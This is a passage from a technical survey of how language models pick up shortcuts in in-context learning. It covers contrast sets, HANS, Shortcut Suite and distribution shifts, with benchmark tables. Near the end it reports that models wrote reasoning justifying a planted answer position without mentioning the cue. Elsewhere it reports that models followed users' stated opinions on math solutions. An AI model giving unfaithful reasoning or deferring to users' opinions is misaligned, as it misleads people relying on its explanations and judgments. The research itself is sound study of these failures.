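Researchers use a contrast set with in-context learning by putting each item after the same demonstrations and checking whether the model answers every item correctly. The demonstrations must stay fixed because changing them can change the model's answer even when the item is the same.

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, tested code-davinci-002, a successor to the original GPT-3, with unedited demonstrations. On film reviews, its accuracy was 94.1% on originals and 93.6% on edits, whereas fine-tuned BERT had lost almost ten points. On BoolQ, code-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 80.0%, and on Quoref its F1 fell from 86.1 to 77.0. They did not report consistency, the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right. But since the model got 5.9% of the original film reviews and 6.4% of the edited ones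 wrong, its consistency there must have been at least 87.7%, well above BERT's 77.8%.

These results leave newer models little room to improve on film reviews. They concern imported shortcuts more than acquired ones, because random demonstrations rarely contain a strong cue. A test for acquired shortcuts would need demonstrations in which a cue appears with one label, followed by pairs whose edits leave the cue unchanged. The control would use the same pairs after balanced demonstrations, in which the cue appears equally often with each label.

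### Edited pairs as demonstrations

An edited pair can also go among the demonstrations, where it is evidence against every cue that its two texts share. For the earlier learner, which expects 10% of labels to be wrong, the pair's two labels have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under the intended rule. A rule based on a shared cue predicts the same label for both texts, so one of the labels must be an error and the probability is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Each pair therefore multiplies the odds of the intended rule over the cue-based rule by nine.

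Fan, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Comparable Demonstrations are Important in In-Context Learning*, tried this with gpt-3.5-turbo, using Kaushik and colleagues' edits. The table compares accuracy, in percent, with random demonstrations and with randomly chosen edited pairs. All the demonstrations were film reviews, and the queries were film reviews or reviews from Yelp and Amazon.

| Demonstrations | Film reviews | Yelp | Amazon |
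|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93.4 → 93.4 | 93.2 → 94.0 | 86.8 → 90.0 |
| 8 | 95.6 → 95.4 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 86.6 → 91.4 |
| 12 | 95.6 → 95.4 | 91.0 → 94.4 | 85.4 → 90.8 |

The pairs made no real difference on film reviews but helped on the other two kinds, as one would expect if ordinary demonstrations taught the model something specific to films. Each figure comes from 500 queries, so a gain of two or three points could easily be chance. But the pairs also improved accuracy by 0.1 to 3.5 points in all six comparisons on an inference dataset from which no demonstrations were drawn.

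Edited pairs also guarantee equal numbers of each label, which random demonstrations do not, but this balance probably isn't the main reason for the gain. Random sets of four demonstrations are usually more imbalanced than random sets of 12, yet the gains on Yelp and Amazon were larger with 12.

Fan and colleagues also showed the model four demonstrations and asked it to guess the instruction behind them. With ordinary demonstrations, its guesses were sometimes too narrow, such as judging reviews of comedies, and sometimes too broad, such as giving "an overall evaluation". Its guesses were clearly better when the demonstrations were edited pairs. This is unusually direct evidence about the rule a model infers, although a model may not apply the rule it describes.

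### An edited copy of the query in the prompt

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang and colleagues put an edited copy of the query into the prompt, along with the copy's correct label. They were concerned that, because language models tend to repeat themselves, a model might copy the label of this nearly identical demonstration, which would always be wrong for the query.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the edited SNLI pairs and on four grammar tasks. In one grammar task, the model had to say whether a sentence contained an adjective, and the edited copy of "The unattractive electrician at those hills is Mitchell" left out "unattractive". The next table gives accuracy in percent before and after they added the edited copy, either as the only demonstration or after 16 ordinary ones.

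| Task | GPT-3.5, no others | GPT-3.5, 16 others | GPT-4, no others | GPT-4, 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, edited premise | 74 → 90 | 83 → 85 | 90 → 89 | 91 → 91 |
| Inference, edited hypothesis | 75 → 88 | 84 → 88 | 90 → 90 | 92 → 92 |
| Main verb in the progressive | 49 → 57 | 51 → 61 | 62 → 84 | 76 → 86 |
| Contains an adjective | 55 → 100 | 81 → 92 | 81 → 99 | 97 → 100 |
| "Hopes to" as opposed to "proved to" | 50 → 53 | 52 → 84 | 53 → 91 | 54 → 87 |
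| Irregular past tense | 63 → 91 | 56 → 86 | 82 → 96 | 89 → 94 |

Accuracy rose in 20 of the 24 comparisons, stayed the same in three and fell by one point in the other. The copy helped most on the grammar tasks, which the models often could not do without it, and least where GPT-4 was already about 90% accurate.

Widespread copying would have produced much lower accuracy. A model that copied the edited copy's label on a fifth of the queries, and was right on 90% of the others, would score 0.8 × 90 = 72%. Gains on other queries could still mask occasional copying. The inference task allows a check for this because it has three labels. Errors caused by copying will match the edited copy's label, while other errors should also fall on the third label. In the two-label grammar tasks, every error matches the copy's label, so errors caused by copying cannot be distinguished from other errors.

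Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understood how the query differed from its edited copy, but the grammar tasks allow a simpler explanation. With two labels, the correct answer is always the opposite of the label on the near-identical demonstration, so a model could score 100% by reversing that label without looking for adjectives. GPT-3.5's jump from 55% to 100% would fit this explanation. It evidently didn't reverse the label on every task, since it reached only 53% on "hopes to" with the edited copy alone. A good control would be to include some copies whose edit leaves the label unchanged, because a model that merely reverses labels would get those queries wrong.

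### Edits that change the cue and keep the answer

The opposite edit changes a suspected cue without changing the correct answer. If the model was right before the edit and wrong after it, the cue probably influenced its answer. Researchers must choose the cue beforehand, but the test shows which cue matters, which a model's failure on a contrast set does not.

ShortcutQA, from *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself* (Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2023), applies this to questions about a passage. GPT-4 edited the passages to exploit shortcuts known from earlier models. It added a distractor, a sentence that answers a similar question, at the beginning or end of the passage, and sometimes lengthened the distractor. It also moved the real answer further from words that occur in the question, and reworded the text around the answer to share fewer words with the question. At most of these steps GPT-4 produced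 several versions, and the one that most misled text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, went into the dataset.

People then checked whether the original answer still held and discarded 18.3% of the 600 items. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the right answer for the two source datasets, SQuAD and NewsQA.

| Model | SQuAD, original | SQuAD, edited | NewsQA, original | NewsQA, edited |
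|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 83.4 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 23.2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 81.7 | 62.7 | 67.6 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4 | 95.6 | 75.7 | 71.3 | 60.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 86.2 | 72.0 | 38.3 | 34.6 |

GPT-4's score on SQuAD fell by almost 20 points on edits that GPT-4 itself had made. The 40.5-point loss for text-davinci-003 is not comparable with the other losses, because that model's errors had guided the choice of edits. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing to avoid this kind of bias.

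Levy and colleagues also ran a control in which GPT-4 extended the passage and rephrased the sentence containing the answer, without instructions about shortcuts. GPT-4's F1 on SQuAD was 87.4 on the original passages, 79.2 after this rewriting and 69.8 on ShortcutQA. Ordinary rewriting accounts for 8.2 of the 17.6 points lost, or nearly half. The other 9.4 points are better evidence of shortcut reliance, but they also include the effect of picking the most misleading version of each edit.

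Levy and colleagues give a figure of 16.7% for how often GPT-4's wrong answers came from the distractor, but their wording doesn't make clear whether this is a share of all questions or only of the errors. If it is a share of all questions, the distractor accounts for most of the errors.

ShortcutQA cannot show whether these shortcuts are acquired or imported, because it changes only the passages and never the demonstrations.

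### The shift in log-odds

Accuracy does not change when a cue makes a model less confident but leaves its answer the same. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) instead compute the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), that the model gives a label on two versions of a text that differ only in the cue, and subtract one from the other. Under certain assumptions, the result equals the difference in how strongly the cue's two values are associated with that label in the training data.

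Suppose a model has to decide whether a biography describes a paralegal or an attorney, and the subject's gender is the cue. By Bayes' rule:

odds of paralegal = odds from the rest of the text × P(gender | paralegal) / P(gender | attorney)

In one of their training sets, 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals were men. The last factor is then 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19 for a man and 19 for a woman. If the rest of a biography makes "paralegal" 90% likely, the odds from the text are 9 to 1. The version about a man then has odds of 9/19, or a probability of 32%, and the version about a woman has odds of 171, or 99.4%. The log odds differ by 2 × ln 19 = 5.89. For a biography whose text favors neither job, the probabilities are 5% and 95%, again a difference of 5.89 in log odds. The odds from the text cancel out, so the researchers do not need to know them or even the correct label.

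The result depends on four main assumptions:

- Among texts with the same label, the cue is independent of the content that determines the label.
- The model's probabilities match those in its training data.
- The edit changes the cue and nothing else.
- The edited texts are of a kind that could have occurred in training.

Real models will not satisfy all of these assumptions, but it is easy to check whether the shift is the same for every text, as it should be if they hold. If the shift varies widely between texts, it still describes how much the edit influenced the model, but no longer measures the association in the training data.

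Matton and colleagues use the shift to decide how to correct a model's predictions, in most cases by averaging them over the edited versions. They tested six open models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged solutions to mathematics problems, each followed by an opinion such as "I think this solution is correct". When these opinions were mostly wrong, the models without fine-tuning had an average AUROC of 0.113. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. Averaging the predictions over the different opinions raised the average AUROC to 0.609.

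For the biographies, the same correction raised AUROC only from 0.762 to 0.792. The models therefore came to the task with a strong tendency to follow the user's opinion and a much weaker reliance on gender. Even after the correction, they judged only 56.5% of the mathematics solutions correctly, so much of their remaining difficulty was with the mathematics itself.

None of these prompts contained demonstrations. To measure an acquired shortcut, researchers could record the shift after balanced demonstrations and again after demonstrations in which the cue is paired with one label. The increase would be the part of the shift the model picked up from the prompt.

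### Flaws in the edits

All of these tests rely on the edit changing only what the researchers intended, which is hard to achieve in natural text. In one of Gardner and colleagues' edited reviews, a film that "is rich" became one that "is low budgeted". The edit changed the sentiment but also added a mention of the film's budget, which could be a cue. If a cue changes with the label, a model that relies on it gets both versions right.

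The review in which "sick" became "happy" has the same weakness. A model that relies only on emotional words would pass that test, as would one that understood the review. Edits such as "is supposed to be fantastic" are a harder test because the positive word stays while the meaning changes.

Some labels are also open to dispute. One premise in Kaushik and colleagues' data describes a woman in the fields with a baby and four other children. The edited hypothesis, that she has many children, is labeled entailment, although some of the children might not be hers. Consistency scores magnify such errors because they require every item in a set to be right. If 5% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a model that always answers correctly would be marked right on every item in only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of sets of four.

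Machine editors may also make all their texts more fluent, or have to rewrite more for one value of the cue than for the other, and the tested model may react to those differences. Matton and colleagues had Claude Opus change the gender in the biographies and Claude Sonnet judge every rewrite. They then automatically checked the length, the gendered words and any remaining mention of the profession. This screening removes the worst edits, but it also leaves out biographies that are hard to edit. For the mathematics problems, they only had to swap one fixed sentence, so those edits were exact.

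Levy and colleagues repeated their procedure with a newer GPT-4, which damaged only 5.5% of the items. They kept all 600 items, so the damaged ones could account for a few points of the drops on that version. Their control with ordinary rewriting is worth copying in other studies because it estimates how much harm an editor does when it isn't targeting a cue. The editor could also change the cue and then change it back. Any difference between the model's answers to the original and restored text would have to come from the editing.

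A contrast set covers only the changes that its editors thought of. *CORE* (2022), which presents a method for generating edits automatically, describes manual rewrites as "prone to systematic omissions". When two workers edited the same film review, the positions they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews, so each edit is one of many possible tests of a review. Gardner and colleagues accept that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power": a failure shows that the model does not apply the intended rule near that item, but a perfect score does not show how the model would handle other edits.

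## Test questions from a different distribution than the demonstrations

Contrast sets stay close to their source data, but an out-of-distribution split draws its queries from a different population of inputs than the demonstrations. Some of these splits use questions that researchers wrote to make a particular cue fail. Others use ordinary datasets from another source, such as tweets when the demonstrations are product reviews, and it is much harder to tell why a model does worse on them.

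### HANS and its three shortcuts

The standard example of the first kind is HANS, a natural language inference benchmark introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever the words match will score 100% on that half and 0% on the other. HANS targets three shortcuts, each a special case of the one before it.

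| Shortcut | Assumption | Pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails anything made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

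For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which it works and five on which it fails, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They tested four models trained on MNLI, a dataset with 392,702 training pairs. Among the training pairs whose hypothesis reuses the premise's words, 2,158 are labeled entailment and only 261 are not, so training rarely penalizes the shortcut. All four models did well on the MNLI test set. On HANS they nearly always predicted entailment, and in most cases got fewer than 10% of the non-entailment pairs right.

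HANS is also harder than MNLI for people. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% for the same population on MNLI. But their HANS scores were similar for entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so difficulty alone does not explain why the models' errors fell almost entirely on one label.

Researchers still use HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned BERT got 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% of the non-entailment pairs right for the three shortcuts. The first figure varied widely between training runs, as *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) had already found. In that study, copies of BERT with similar MNLI scores got 5% to 55% of the same kind of pair right.

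### HANS after ordinary demonstrations

Si, Gan and colleagues gave code-davinci-002 16 random demonstrations from MNLI. It scored 77.6% on MNLI and 75.3% on HANS, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, fell from 89.1% to 77.1%. The prompted model's overall drop was small, but its accuracy varied widely within HANS. On lexical overlap, it scored higher on examples without entailment (96.9%) than on those with it (87.9%). On the other two shortcuts, it showed the expected weakness on examples without entailment, scoring 53.7% for subsequences and 42.2% for constituents, compared with 84.0% and 87.2% on examples with entailment.

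The model almost certainly had these shortcuts before it saw the demonstrations. Fewer than one in 150 MNLI training pairs has a hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise. At that rate, a random set of 16 demonstrations would include such a pair about 9% of the time. The demonstrations could still have contained a weaker link between partial overlap and entailment.

Another of their tests, in which the model judged whether two questions meant the same thing, gives weak evidence of such a link. The demonstrations came from QQP, and the queries came from either QQP or PAWS, whose paired questions share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Going from four demonstrations to 16 raised accuracy on QQP from 78.2% to 83.5% but lowered it on PAWS from 80.5% to 73.7%. The extra demonstrations may have taught the model that questions with shared words mean the same thing, or they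 may just have made it say "same" more often. Accuracy by label would help to distinguish the two.

### Shortcut Suite

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, combined the three HANS shortcuts with three further cues in a benchmark called Shortcut Suite. They started from 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs, divided equally among entailment, neutral and contradiction, and changed them in one of three ways:

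- for negation, they added an always-true phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis
- for position, they added a phrase such as "and red is red" five times, at the start or end of the premise or hypothesis
- for style, they rewrote the premise in the English of the Bible

They tested eight models with and without demonstrations, and in each case with and without chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The table shows accuracy in percent with three demonstrations and no chain-of-thought. For the HANS shortcuts, the first figure is for entailment and the second for non-entailment.

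| Model | Ordinary pairs | Negation | Position | Style | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.7 | 50.0 | 47.8 | 49.5 | 93.3 / 38.7 | 91.3 / 23.3 | 96.7 / 9.3 |
| GPT-4 | 83.9 | 49.7 | 69.7 | 72.0 | 96.7 / 99.3 | 91.3 / 71.3 | 94.0 / 92.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 77.9 | 45.6 | 55.3 | 60.5 | 95.3 / 92.9 | 94.0 / 37.0 | 95.8 / 30.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.2 | 37.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 66.5 / 75.3 | 53.3 / 59.5 | 55.9 / 33.1 |
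| Llama 2 13B | 59.1 | 50.3 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 97.5 / 48.5 | 87.3 / 12.4 | 92.4 / 12.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.8 | 45.2 | 53.7 | 50.8 | 100.0 / 3.6 | 99.8 / 3.1 | 99.6 / 1.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 35.6 | 32.5 | 32.6 | 34.7 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.9 | 40.9 | 47.6 | 56.4 | 84.4 / 84.7 | 73.3 / 57.7 | 72.1 / 48.0 |

The three demonstrations were random MNLI pairs with no added cue, so this tests imported shortcuts under few-shot prompting, not acquired ones. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues do suggest that models pick up biases from the demonstrations, because several models did worse with demonstrations than without them. The clearest case is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they also tested with a third kind of prompt, using demonstrations from the same set as the queries.

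| Demonstrations for GPT-3.5 Turbo | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 / 83.8 | 58.6 / 58.3 | 67.5 / 40.2 |
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 93.3 / 38.7 | 91.3 / 23.3 | 96.7 / 9.3 |
| Pairs from the same set | 86.3 / 90.3 | 81.7 / 56.3 | 82.3 / 35.0 |

With ordinary demonstrations, average accuracy across the two labels hardly changed for subsequences (from 58.5% to 57.3%) or constituents (from 53.9% to 53.0%). In these cases, the model had mostly just become more likely to answer "entailment". An uneven mix of labels in the demonstrations could have caused that even if word overlap played no role, since three random demonstrations include all three labels only 22% of the time. For lexical overlap, the average fell from 76.7% to 66.0%, which is a real loss of accuracy.

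Averaged over both labels, demonstrations from the same set beat an empty prompt by 5 to 12 points for all three shortcuts, so examples that contradict the shortcut did help. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues conclude that even these demonstrations left the model worse off than none, but that is true only of the non-entailment pairs for subsequences and constituents.

### A shortcut or a fixed answer?

ChatGLM3-6B scored 100% when the correct answer was "entailment" and 0% when it wasn't, which is the pattern expected on HANS from a model that relies on word overlap. A model that always answers "entailment" would get the same scores, and would also get a third of the ordinary pairs right. ChatGLM3-6B got 35.6% of those right, and its scores on negation, position and style were also close to a third, so it more likely gave the same answer almost every time than relied on word overlap.

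The same check gives a different result for Llama 2 70B. Its 57.8% accuracy on ordinary pairs means it correctly rejected entailment in at least 37% of the non-entailment pairs, even if it got every entailment pair right. On HANS, it rejected entailment in under 4% of the non-entailment pairs. Something about the HANS pairs made it answer "entailment" more often, and overlap is the obvious candidate.

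A direct control would add non-entailment pairs whose sentences share few words. A model that relies on overlap should get these right, whereas a model that always predicts "entailment" will get them wrong. Researchers could take most of these pairs from MNLI. Even without them, reporting accuracy on the ordinary pairs separately for each label would help.

A model that favors one answer can also look robust. HANS counts both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment, so a model that always answered "neutral" would score 100% on the non-entailment half. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) nevertheless treats accuracy on that half as the key measure of reliance on shallow heuristics. On the lexical overlap pairs, Mistral 7B without demonstrations got 96.2% of the non-entailment pairs right but only 53.9% of the entailment pairs.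 It also answered "neutral" too often on ordinary pairs, which probably accounts for part of the 96.2%. *UNMASK* found a similar effect with a method for removing shortcuts from BERT. The method raised accuracy on all three kinds of non-entailment pair by at least 28 points, but overall accuracy rose by only 5 because accuracy on entailment fell to 72%.

### Cues that are partly legitimate

A model should take some notice of word overlap, because sentences that share words are more likely to be related. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate cues of this sort from irrelevant ones by means of two probabilities:

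- necessity: the probability that the correct label changes if the cue changes
- sufficiency: the probability that adding the cue to a text with a different label produces the label in question

The name of a director in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency for the label, since replacing "Spielberg" with another name leaves the review as positive as before. The word "not" is often necessary for the label "contradiction". For example, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise saying that the differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time", and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But "not" is rarely sufficient, because many sentences that contain it don't contradict the premise.

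Changing the cue and checking that the answer stays the same works only when the cue is irrelevant to the correct answer. If the cue is "not", a model that understood the sentence would change its answer and appear to fail. For cues like this, researchers have to keep the cue and change the rest of the text until the correct label differs, as HANS does with word overlap. But these changes also introduce new features. Many HANS pairs depend on passives or on adverbs such as "probably", which are rare in MNLI.

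Joshi and colleagues estimated how much this matters by comparing HANS with MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. On non-entailment pairs, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on HANS and 93.6% on the MNLI pairs, while BERT scored 12.9% and 82.5%. A low HANS score therefore overstates how often overlap would mislead these models in more ordinary sentences.

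The comparison probably understates the problem too. McCoy and colleagues found that in 133 of the 261 high-overlap MNLI training pairs without entailment, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right with a second shortcut based on negation. BERT also chose "entailment" 87% of the time when the construction was unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity explains why a model would be unsure, but not why it would favor one answer so strongly. BERT seems to have relied on overlap when it could not work out the sentence.

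### Confused or misled?

Shortcut Suite adds phrases such as "green is not red" to the end of sentences. Negation usually matters to the answer, but here it doesn't, because the phrase is true whatever the premise says. Without demonstrations, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% on ordinary pairs to 54.3% on pairs with such a phrase. GPT-4 may associate negation with contradiction, or an unrelated remark about colours may simply make the sentence confusing.

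The wrong answers can help distinguish these explanations. A shortcut from negation to contradiction should produce more "contradiction" answers, while confusion should mostly produce "neutral". Some "neutral" answers are understandable, since a premise about the Old Testament gives no information about green or red. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues describe a model that answered "neutral" when a premise repeated "red is red" several times, on the grounds that the premise had no logical connection to the hypothesis. That answer is wrong, but it shows no sign of a learned link between a cue and a label.

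GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B answered "contradiction" more often on the negation set than on ordinary pairs, which is evidence of a shortcut in both models. Accuracy alone would not have revealed it in Llama 2 13B, which scored 54.3% on ordinary pairs and 54.6% on the negation set. That model favoured "entailment" on ordinary pairs, so the shortcut may have corrected as many answers as it spoiled.

For the other models, the fall in accuracy on this set is weak evidence. Even for GPT-4, confusion may explain much of the loss. The same kind of phrase lowered its accuracy by only 2.8 points when the task was to judge the sentiment of film reviews, where an extra statement does not have to follow from anything. Adding "and green is green" once to the same hypotheses would be a good control. The position set is close to this control, but it repeats the phrase five times and puts it in several places.

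### Word order or sentence structure

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) controlled both the demonstrations and the queries. In one task, the model had to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb such as "have" to the front. Two rules give the right question for a demonstration such as "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn". One rule moves the main auxiliary, which is identified by the structure of the sentence, and the other moves the first auxiliary, which is identified by word order alone.

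The two rules produce different questions from "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks". The question should begin with "Haven't", but a model that moves the first auxiliary will begin with "Have". A second task asked models to change past-tense verbs to the present. Under the intended rule, each verb agrees with its subject rather than with the nearest noun, as it does under the competing rule.

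Prompts had up to eight demonstrations, and each task had 100 queries on which the rules agreed and 100 on which they disagreed. The first set tests whether a model can do the task at all, which HANS does not check. GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) and GPT-3.5 Turbo failed this test. The other eight models passed, but their results on the second set differed greatly.

Model size did not explain the differences well. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters, clearly outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at forming questions and roughly matched it on tense. Code-davinci-002 was the best of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Mueller and colleagues attribute these results to training on code, which is full of nested structures. The comparison is suggestive, but CodeLlama also had 500 billion more tokens of training than Llama 2 and, unlike Llama 2, had instruction training. OpenAI has not published details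 of its models' training data. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, did at least as well as related models when the rules agreed but worse when they disagreed, a finding Mueller and colleagues call preliminary.

Most errors in forming questions came from moving whichever auxiliary was not negated, a rule that the design had not included. The table shows the first word of the question under each rule.

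| Statement | Main auxiliary | First auxiliary | Auxiliary without negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak | Hasn't | Has | Has |
| The unicorn that hasn't entertained the newts has observed the yak | Has | Hasn't | Has |

A model that follows the unplanned rule gets the second statement right and the first one wrong. If the queries were split evenly between the two types, it would score 50%, which would look like an even mixture of the two planned rules. The demonstrations did not support the unplanned rule, because half of their verbs were negated. Mueller and colleagues suggest that models prefer forms more frequent in ordinary text, which would make this rule an imported shortcut.

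Part of code-davinci-002's success also depended on what it already knew about grammatical terms. Some prompts included reasoning written as Python code, with variable names such as "main_subject". Replacing these names with nonsense words lowered code-davinci-002's accuracy from 97% to 76%, but GPT-4's only from 97% to 96%.

### When written reasoning helps

Chain-of-thought often improved accuracy at forming questions when the two rules gave the same answer, but not when they gave different answers. On tense, reasoning in words lowered accuracy in both cases, while reasoning in code lowered it only when the answers differed. A developer who tested a prompt only on queries like the demonstrations would have missed the drop from reasoning in code and the lack of improvement in forming questions.

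Mueller and colleagues also tested the models on HANS after giving them eight demonstrations from MNLI. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over the three shortcuts, without and with written reasoning.

| Model | Non-entailment | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 82 → 2 | 56 → 99 |
| code-davinci-002 | 81 → 59 | 92 → 97 |
| text-davinci-002 | 91 → 57 | 72 → 97 |
| text-davinci-003 | 70 → 48 | 97 → 100 |
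| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39 → 9 | 82 → 8 |
| GPT-4 | 64 → 58 | 97 → 97 |
| PaLM | 60 → 55 | 98 → 99 |
| Flan-PaLM | 39 → 46 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama 2 | 68 → 51 | 94 → 98 |
| CodeLlama | 69 → 79 | 89 → 68 |

Accuracy on non-entailment fell for eight of the ten models, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought can make models rely more on shortcuts. Training on code gave no clear advantage here. GPT-3.5 Turbo probably often failed to give a usable answer, since its scores of 8% and 9% fit neither a shortcut nor a fixed answer. Text-davinci-001 may again have answered "entailment" to almost everything, which would explain its scores of 99% and 2%.

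Yuan, Zhao and colleagues conclude the opposite, that chain-of-thought notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, but their results are mixed. With demonstrations, chain-of-thought raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 3.6% to 66.2% on non-entailment pairs that test for the lexical overlap shortcut. On the same pairs, it lowered Gemini Pro's accuracy from 92.9% to 64.5% and Mistral 7B's from 84.7% to 58.6%.

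The content of the reasoning may matter more than whether the demonstrations include it. In one of Mueller and colleagues' demonstrations, the reasoning lists what the two sentences have in common, such as "regulations" being the agent in both, and is followed by the answer "Yes". A model could easily learn from this to look for matching parts, which is close to the shortcut that HANS is meant to detect. Demonstrations whose reasoning also lists differences would test this explanation.

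### Natural shifts and harder questions

When the queries come from an ordinary dataset, nobody has arranged for a particular cue to fail, and a fall in accuracy may only mean that the new questions are harder. The fall has two parts. Let A(d, q) be accuracy with demonstrations from dataset d and queries from dataset q. Then:

A(old, old) − A(old, new) = [A(old, old) − A(new, new)] + [A(new, new) − A(old, new)]

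The first bracket compares the datasets when each has its own demonstrations, so it largely reflects how hard they are. The second measures how much performance drops when the demonstrations come from the wrong dataset. If a model acquires a shortcut that works only on the old dataset, the resulting drop should appear in the second bracket.

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) report the necessary figures for several models on BOSS, a benchmark of five tasks and 20 datasets. Si, Gan and colleagues report them for code-davinci-002, with demonstrations from six reading-comprehension datasets and queries from six others. The scores are accuracy in percent, or F1 for questions about a passage.

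| Model | Old → new | A(old, old) | A(old, new) | A(new, new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | Six reading datasets → six others | 79.8 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | Amazon reviews → DynaSent | 84.6 | 74.9 | 75.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | MNLI → ANLI | 71.2 | 50.9 | 49.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | SQuAD → NewsQA | 82.8 | 50.4 | 56.6 |
| LLaMA 7B | Amazon reviews → film reviews | 84.3 | 59.1 | 53.8 |

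Demonstrations from the new dataset made little difference in the first three rows and lowered performance in the last. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo gained clearly on NewsQA, recovering about 6 of the 32 points it had lost. Yuan, Chen and colleagues suggest that these demonstrations gave the model more precise instructions, because question-answering datasets differ in text length or question style. Shortcuts learned from the demonstrations therefore explain little of these drops in performance.

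To build BOSS, Yuan, Chen and colleagues trained a model on one dataset and preferred test datasets on which its accuracy fell furthest. For sentiment, they left out the IMDb film reviews, on which the model scored 92.7%, and included DynaSent, on which it scored 47.4%. Annotators wrote part of DynaSent to fool a model, as they did all the hypotheses in ANLI, which is also in BOSS. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) defines its out-of-distribution data as the splits on which a model performs poorly. Such questions may be hard because a shortcut carried over from the demonstrations fails on them, or because they are difficult for any reader, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two.

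A difference in the mix of labels can also produce a large drop in accuracy. With demonstrations from Civil Comments, LLaMA 7B correctly classified 89.7% of Civil Comments as toxic or harmless, but only 20.2% of AdvCivil, a set of comments altered to fool a classifier. Without demonstrations, T0-3B had nearly the reverse scores, 10.6% and 80.9%. If about 90% of Civil Comments are harmless and about 80% of AdvCivil is toxic, LLaMA 7B would get about these scores by always answering "harmless", and T0-3B by always answering "toxic".

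It is also uncertain which datasets are new to a language model. Yuan, Chen and colleagues point out that any public dataset may have been in a model's training data, and *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) describes the distance between training and test data as inherently difficult to quantify.

Keeping the queries fixed and changing only the demonstrations ensures that harder questions can't explain a drop in accuracy. Wei and colleagues did this with four InstructGPT models, using arbitrary labels and 100 SST-2 film reviews as queries. When the demonstrations came from Rotten Tomatoes, another film-review dataset, instead of SST-2, the accuracy of the two smaller models fell from 80% to 44% and from 91% to 61%. The two larger models lost only 4 points and 1 point. The smaller models had evidently learned something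 from the SST-2 demonstrations that depended on the dataset, possibly a cue or just a resemblance between the demonstrations and the queries.

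## Repeated answer positions, and whether the model's reasoning mentions them

If the right answer to every demonstration in a multiple-choice prompt is option (A), position becomes a cue, because a model could answer them all correctly without reading the questions. Researchers can plant this cue just by reordering the options. They can also ask the model to reason in writing before it answers, and check whether the reasoning mentions the pattern.

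Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to the summary by Chua, Rees and colleagues in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), the models wrote reasoning that justified (A) on a new question and did not mention the pattern. But when Chua and colleagues tried the same cue on GPT-3.5 Turbo, it changed too few answers to be useful, so they left the cue out of their main tests.

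### A-not-B

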